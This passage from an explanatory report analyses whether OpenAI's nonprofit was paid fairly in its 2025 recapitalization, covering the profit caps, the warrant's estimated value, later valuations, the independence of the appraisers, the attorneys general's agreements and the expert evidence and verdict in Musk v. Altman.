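The best argument for the deal is that the nonprofit can use the money now. The nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million on hand, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times article. It gave away about $41 million that year. By December 2026, it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Even *Not For Private Gain* (2026), which describes the restructuring as a major loss for the public, counts earlier spending as a benefit.

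Ordinary shares are also safer to own. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that the nonprofit now gains whenever the other owners do, and no longer depends on private contracts whose caps the company could raise. Money may also matter less in the futures where the old rights would have paid most, so a few billion dollars before AGI could do more good than a trillion afterwards. OpenAI had warned that it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

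Critics reply that the residual interest was meant for those futures. Altman once said that if OpenAI built AGI, the value it might capture was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". Under the new terms, investors and employees keep most of it. Not For Private Gain reasonably proposed comparing the shares and the warrant with the expected value of the old rights, using the financial projections OpenAI has shown its investors. The group thought the new package was unlikely to match the old one. Outsiders cannot make this comparison without the caps, the warrant's terms and the projections.

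Mowshowitz also questioned whether OpenAI had to remove the old caps. New investors might have insisted on uncapped shares, but that was no reason to lift the caps on existing investors. He did not believe that those who had bought in at under $200 billion would demand refunds from a company worth $500 billion. OpenAI could answer that mixing capped and uncapped claims would have kept its structure as confusing as before. That is a real drawback, but earlier investors gained a great deal from the simpler structure, and the nonprofit could have asked them to pay for it.

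How good the exchange was depends mostly on the caps. If they really were going to rise by 20 percent a year, the nonprofit probably did well to swap an uncertain claim for a quarter of the company. If they were fixed at close to Levine's total, it sold too cheaply, and the warrant is unlikely to make up the difference.

### What the stake is worth now

On 1 December 2026 the New York Times reported on the nonprofit's first tax filing since the restructuring. The nonprofit's holdings were worth $167 billion at the end of 2025, of which $140.2 billion was equity. If the nonprofit still owned 26 percent of the company, the whole company was worth $539 billion by that measure.

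The other $26.8 billion is in rights to shares, probably the warrant. OpenAI has announced no other right to further shares, and according to the Times article, as quoted by Slashdot, the 26 percent did not include these rights. 凤凰网 describes the holdings as equity and warrants. None of these reports explains how the nonprofit arrived at the value.

The amount is believable for a warrant so far from paying out. Black–Scholes, the standard formula for pricing such rights, depends heavily on how much the share price moves from year to year. Suppose the warrant has 15 years to run and a purchase price ten times today's share price, with interest at 4 percent and yearly volatility guessed at 40 to 60 percent. The right to buy one share is then worth about 20 to 50 percent of the share's current price, and $26.8 billion would correspond to rights over roughly 10 to 24 percent of the company. This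 is only a rough estimate of a number OpenAI has not released. If the nonprofit took its gain in stock, it would receive fewer shares than those rights cover.

The stake has gained value since the filing date, but its present size is unclear. In May 2026, California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI* gave the company's valuation as $852 billion, and 26 percent of that is $222 billion. Published estimates of the nonprofit's worth were lower. The title of *Is OpenAI’s new foundation a $180 billion distraction?* gives one figure, and in September Not For Private Gain put the stake at close to $200 billion. If both estimates assumed a company valuation of $852 billion, the nonprofit's share had fallen to between 21 and 23 percent, and new share issues could explain the drop. But the estimates may have used an older valuation.

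In November, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reported a much higher valuation of $1.25 trillion. At that price, an undiluted 26 percent would be worth $325 billion, and a share of 21 to 23 percent about $260 billion to $290 billion. The price is not yet firm. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that OpenAI had wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but lowered both targets when investors showed less interest than it expected. In December, it was still trying to complete a round of up to $20 billion. Issuing $20 billion in new shares would reduce a 26 percent stake to 25.6 percent.

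A larger reduction could come from OpenAI's proposal that AI companies each give the US government a 5 percent stake. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had not said whose shares it would use. If it issued new shares, every owner would be diluted, and the nonprofit's holding would fall from 26 percent to 24.7 percent. If the shares came from the nonprofit, its holding would fall to 21 percent, a gift of $62.5 billion at the November valuation, while the other owners gave up nothing.

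The higher valuation also makes the old rights look better in hindsight. In the invented example, chances of 70, 15 and 15 percent give an average payout of $1.25 trillion. With the caps fixed at $1 trillion, the old rights would be worth $613 billion and the shares $325 billion. But a fair price depends on what a buyer and seller could know when they made the deal. In October 2025 the nonprofit's directors had to estimate the chances of different payouts, though unlike their critics they could look up the caps.

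## Who checked the price

People outside OpenAI rely on those who valued the exchange for assurance that the nonprofit got a fair price. An independent appraisal is a valuation by an expert who does not answer to the buyer or anyone else who gains from a low or high price.

Whether a valuation is independent depends first on who hired the appraiser, but what the client asked also matters. A banker asked only whether $130 billion is within a reasonable range can honestly say yes, even if the charity could have got $180 billion. Outsiders also can't find a bad assumption in a valuation they aren't allowed to read.

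### Four valuations

| Valuation | Who hired the appraiser | What the client asked | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 transfer | The nonprofit's board, according to OpenAI | The value of the assets it was transferring | OpenAI's description only |
| Late 2024 talks | OpenAI as a whole; Microsoft had its own bank | Mainly how to divide the company with Microsoft | Press reports of the offer |
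| 2025 restructuring | Not disclosed beyond "independent financial advisors" | Whether the nonprofit's stake was fair | The size of the stake, not the reasoning |
| Delaware's review | The state's attorney general | Whether the deal treated the nonprofit fairly | The name of the bank |

The 2019 valuation appears to pass the first test, since OpenAI told California's attorney general that the nonprofit's own board had asked for it. But the staff were moving to the new company and would own part of it, which gave them a reason to prefer a low figure. OpenAI's letter doesn't name the appraiser or give the value. A 2019 price for research assets is also little help in estimating what the profit rights were worth six years later. And because the nonprofit was keeping control, the appraiser didn't need to price it.

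By late 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft each had a bank, but the nonprofit may not have had its own. Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours that she thought OpenAI had Goldman Sachs and Microsoft had Morgan Stanley, though she wasn't certain. As she understood it, OpenAI's bank represented the whole organisation against Microsoft. That would have helped the nonprofit only up to a point, because employees and other investors were also on OpenAI's side and stood to keep whatever the nonprofit didn't get. The nonprofit had separate lawyers, whom Chan Loui considered good. She hoped it also had its own valuation experts, but knew of none.

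OpenAI did not say whether the independent financial advisers it promised in December 2024 and May 2025 would work for the nonprofit alone. An adviser to the whole group could be independent of Microsoft but still work for a client whose managers wanted the nonprofit to have a smaller stake.

Delaware's choice of appraiser was the best of the four. Zeff (2025), in *Delaware attorney general reportedly hires a bank to evaluate OpenAI’s restructuring plan*, wrote that the state wanted an independent evaluation of the equity the nonprofit would receive. The Delaware Department of Justice later named the bank as Moelis & Company. The attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries and had no shares to gain or lose.

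The state's announcement doesn't include Moelis's valuation, its method, or its view on whether 26 percent was enough. Jennings did not object to the deal, so Moelis probably didn't tell her that it was plainly unfair. But she was also bargaining over safety and governance, and could have accepted less money for the nonprofit in return for concessions on those.

### Whether anyone bargained for the nonprofit

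An appraisal matters less when two parties bargain hard, because the price they reach is evidence of fair market value. Lawyers call this an arm's-length transaction, in which each party bargains only for its own side. Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours that the sale had to meet this standard, but Wiblin found it hard to see how it could. Altman, who ran the business that wanted the change, sat on the nonprofit's board, and investors could reclaim $6.6 billion if the change didn't happen.

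Chan Loui agreed that Altman's interests conflicted with the nonprofit's, especially now that he wanted equity. She thought he could present his case to the board but had to stay out of its discussion and vote. Nearly all the employees had a financial interest in the for-profit, so few people other than the directors were left to stand up for the charity. Seven of the nine directors had joined within the past year. She said people assumed the new directors were there because they were "friendlier to Sam Altman", but she hoped they would still use independent judgement.

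OpenAI replied to such doubts in its May 2025 letter by listing eight independent directors, including a former Treasury secretary and a former head of the Gates Foundation, and mentioning a stronger conflict-of-interest policy. It also wrote that it had negotiated all its arrangements with Microsoft at arm's length, and that Microsoft had never had a vote on the nonprofit's board. The deal then still had to clear a review by two attorneys general, who had been examining OpenAI's plans for more than a year.

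These safeguards gave the nonprofit some protection. Directors with established reputations and no shares in OpenAI had little to lose by refusing a bad offer, and they knew that officials with the power to sue would examine the terms. But Microsoft was only one of the parties that gained from a smaller nonprofit stake. In its letter, OpenAI makes no similar claim about bargaining with employees or other investors.

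The final structure made the directors' position more awkward, because all but one of them also sat on the new company's board. Not For Private Gain warned that such directors would find it hard to keep their two sets of duties separate, even if they acted in good faith. The campaigners also objected that some directors OpenAI counted as independent had ties to it through other organisations. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, the company's board decides which directors are independent.

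The same agreement requires directors who serve on both boards to take yearly training on their duties. It also required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board. Training may help directors notice a conflict of interest, but it doesn't remove the conflict. That second director came too late to affect the price, because the board had to approve the exchange before it could close.

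### The petition and the health insurers

On 9 April 2025, nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to block the restructuring, have the nonprofit's assets properly valued, and give those assets to charities "fully independent of OpenAI". The transfer would have addressed the problem of a friendly board by removing the assets from its control.

*What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* reports that OpenAI's answer of 15 May became public after the newsletter Obsolete obtained it. By then OpenAI had announced that the nonprofit would keep control. OpenAI wrote that the petitioners wanted to stop a plan that no longer existed, and that their valuation assumed a change of control that would not happen. It also wrote that nobody had diverted the nonprofit's assets.

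This is a good answer to the demand for new charities. A separate foundation would have had no power over the company, so moving the assets there could have left the public worse off. But it does not answer the demand for a valuation, because the nonprofit was still going to exchange its profit rights for ordinary shares, and somebody had to decide how many shares those rights were worth. OpenAI acknowledged this when it promised to consult financial advisors.

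The petitioners' main precedent was the conversion of California's nonprofit health providers in the 1990s. In the best-known case, the insurer Blue Cross of California moved most of its business into a for-profit company, WellPoint, in 1993. The state insisted that the public be paid, and in 1996 two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, received assets worth roughly $3 billion. Much of that value was in WellPoint shares, which already traded on the stock market, so regulators had a public price to work from. OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded, and its valuation came from private deals with selected investors.

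OpenAI rejected the comparison, arguing that its nonprofit was not converting into a for-profit and that the health cases relied on a statute that did not apply to it. The section of California law it cites covers nonprofits that operate or control a health facility, so OpenAI is right that the statute gave Bonta no special power over an AI company. But the general rule that a charity must receive fair value doesn't depend on that statute, and OpenAI claimed to have followed the rule in 2019.

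The Blue Cross case is therefore weak support for taking the assets away from OpenAI's nonprofit, but it is a useful example of a state making sure a charity was paid. It also suggests that a large payment can still be too low. Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours that Horwitz, an expert on these conversions, thought a couple of the resulting foundations, though large, should have received much more.

### What the attorneys general decided

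Both states announced on 28 October 2025 that they would not object. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general described a "robust investigation" lasting a year and a half and said he had won concessions to keep charitable assets for their intended purpose. He gave no figure for the nonprofit's stake.

Jennings had said that one of her aims was fair financial treatment of the nonprofit. But the conditions in the Delaware Department of Justice announcement concern the nonprofit's powers, the company's mission, safety decisions and access to technology. None sets a minimum number of shares or a minimum value.

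California's full agreement doesn't set a price either. Its 28 numbered paragraphs contain no percentage, dollar value or warrant terms. Only one paragraph concerns the price. In it, the California Attorney General agrees not to object, relying on several statements from OpenAI, including that the deal is "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit.

That phrase closely resembles the standard wording of a fairness opinion, a letter in which a bank tells a company's board that the terms of a deal are acceptable. The bank usually assesses whether the price falls within a reasonable range, not whether its client could have got more. The wording suggests OpenAI's advisors may have written such a letter. But the agreement attributes the claim of fairness to OpenAI, not the state. In the agreement's last paragraph, Bonta's office says it relied "solely" on OpenAI's information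 and statements and knew of no facts that contradicted them.

California may have checked the price privately. The agreement mentions advisors to Attorney General Bonta, and his office may have done calculations that it didn't publish. The agreement also reserves all the state's rights, and the promise not to object depends on OpenAI having left out no important facts. If OpenAI had misled the state about the nonprofit's old profit rights, Bonta would have grounds to reopen the matter.

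The agreement gives the nonprofit one benefit that the $130 billion figure doesn't include. The company must provide the staff, research, AI models and other services that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what it needs, the nonprofit's board decides. This could be worth a lot to a foundation that funds scientific research, depending on how much the board asks for.

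California also arranged for better checks on some later deals. Before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, the state may hire its own experts at the nonprofit's expense. The agreement doesn't require the state to publish the experts' findings.

### The evidence in Musk v. Altman

The trial of Musk's lawsuit in Oakland in spring 2026 gave experts a chance to argue in public about whether the nonprofit had been treated fairly. Musk had sued in August 2024 as a former donor. He claimed that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped. While the case was pending, Bonta's office refused to let Musk sue on the state's behalf.

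David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, was Musk's expert on nonprofits. He testified that the nonprofit gave up significant value in both Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 and the 2025 recapitalization without properly evaluating what it got in return, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. A defence lawyer pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was now worth an estimated $200 billion and asked what part of its mission it couldn't afford. Schizer replied that it could have had more money if the board had done its job.

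His reply was sound, because a large payment can still be too small. But most of his evidence was about how the board made its decisions, and a board may get a good price even if it decides carelessly. He also based his opinions on facts that Musk's lawyers had asked him to assume.

According to Local News Matters, John Coates, a Harvard law professor who testified for OpenAI, said that some of Schizer's opinions had no quantitative analysis behind them, and disputed that the nonprofit had been treated unfairly. Coates accepted that the nonprofit would have owned a larger share if OpenAI had never taken outside money, but said the company would then have been much smaller. In TechYes' *John Coates, OpenAI’s expert witness, is running a demolition derby* (2026), he prefers 30 percent of $200 billion to a much larger share of a much smaller company.

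Thirty percent of $200 billion is $60 billion, so Coates is right unless the nonprofit could have built a business worth at least that much without investors. Coates's comparison justifies taking investment, but not the particular terms. It leaves out the possibilities that Microsoft might have accepted a smaller share in 2023 and that the nonprofit might have asked for more in 2025, when it agreed to lift the caps.

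### How Musk's expert reached $134 billion

Musk asked the court to make the defendants hand over as much as $134 billion. Shortly before the trial, he said the money should go to "the OpenAI charity" and not to him. His damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, had not calculated the figure as an estimate of what the nonprofit was owed, though Musk's request to send the money there makes it look like one.

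The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) describes the method. Wazzan estimated that 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value came from Musk's contributions. He based this on four things:

- Musk's share of the money OpenAI received before he left in 2018
- the stake Musk would have had under a 2017 proposal for dividing ownership among the founders
- Musk's stake in his own AI company, xAI
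- Musk's contributions other than money

Wazzan then applied the percentage to the gains that OpenAI and Microsoft had allegedly made through wrongdoing. Compass Lexecon (2026), a consulting firm that worked for OpenAI on the case, gives his range as $79 billion to $135 billion. If he used 50 percent for the low figure and 75 percent for the high one, he started from gains of about $158 billion to $180 billion.

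None of the four factors measures what the nonprofit gave up. Musk's stake in xAI, for example, has no bearing on the value of OpenAI's profit caps. The calculation also assumes that the defendants did something wrong, as damages experts are allowed to do. The defendants accused Wazzan of picking convenient factors and counting some of the money twice. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let him testify, but she only had to decide whether his method was reliable enough for a jury to hear, not whether she agreed with his result.

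In the same order, she kept the attorneys general's decisions from the jury. OpenAI's witnesses could say that they had negotiated with the two states, but not how the reviews ended. Nobody from either office was going to testify, so Musk's lawyers could not have questioned anyone about the decisions.

### A verdict about time

On 18 May 2026, the jury deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. OpenAI had argued that any harm Musk complained of happened before 2021, more than four years before the recapitalization. Neither the judge nor the jury decided whether 26 percent was a fair price.

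The verdict also ended the second part of the trial, on remedies, where the financial experts were due to testify. One of them was Ilya Strebulaev, a Stanford finance professor working for OpenAI. Compass Lexecon reports that he had analysed the economics of the 2025 recapitalization and submitted written testimony answering Wazzan before the judge halted the proceedings.

The American Bazaar reported that Musk called the ruling a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He is right that the court did not rule on the merits, but that doesn't make his claims stronger. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, said such rulings can be appealed only in rare circumstances because the time limit is usually a clear rule. Press coverage up to early December 2026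 shows no decision on an appeal. Even if Musk won an appeal, he would regain only the right to pursue his claims, and a court would still have to decide whether the nonprofit was underpaid.
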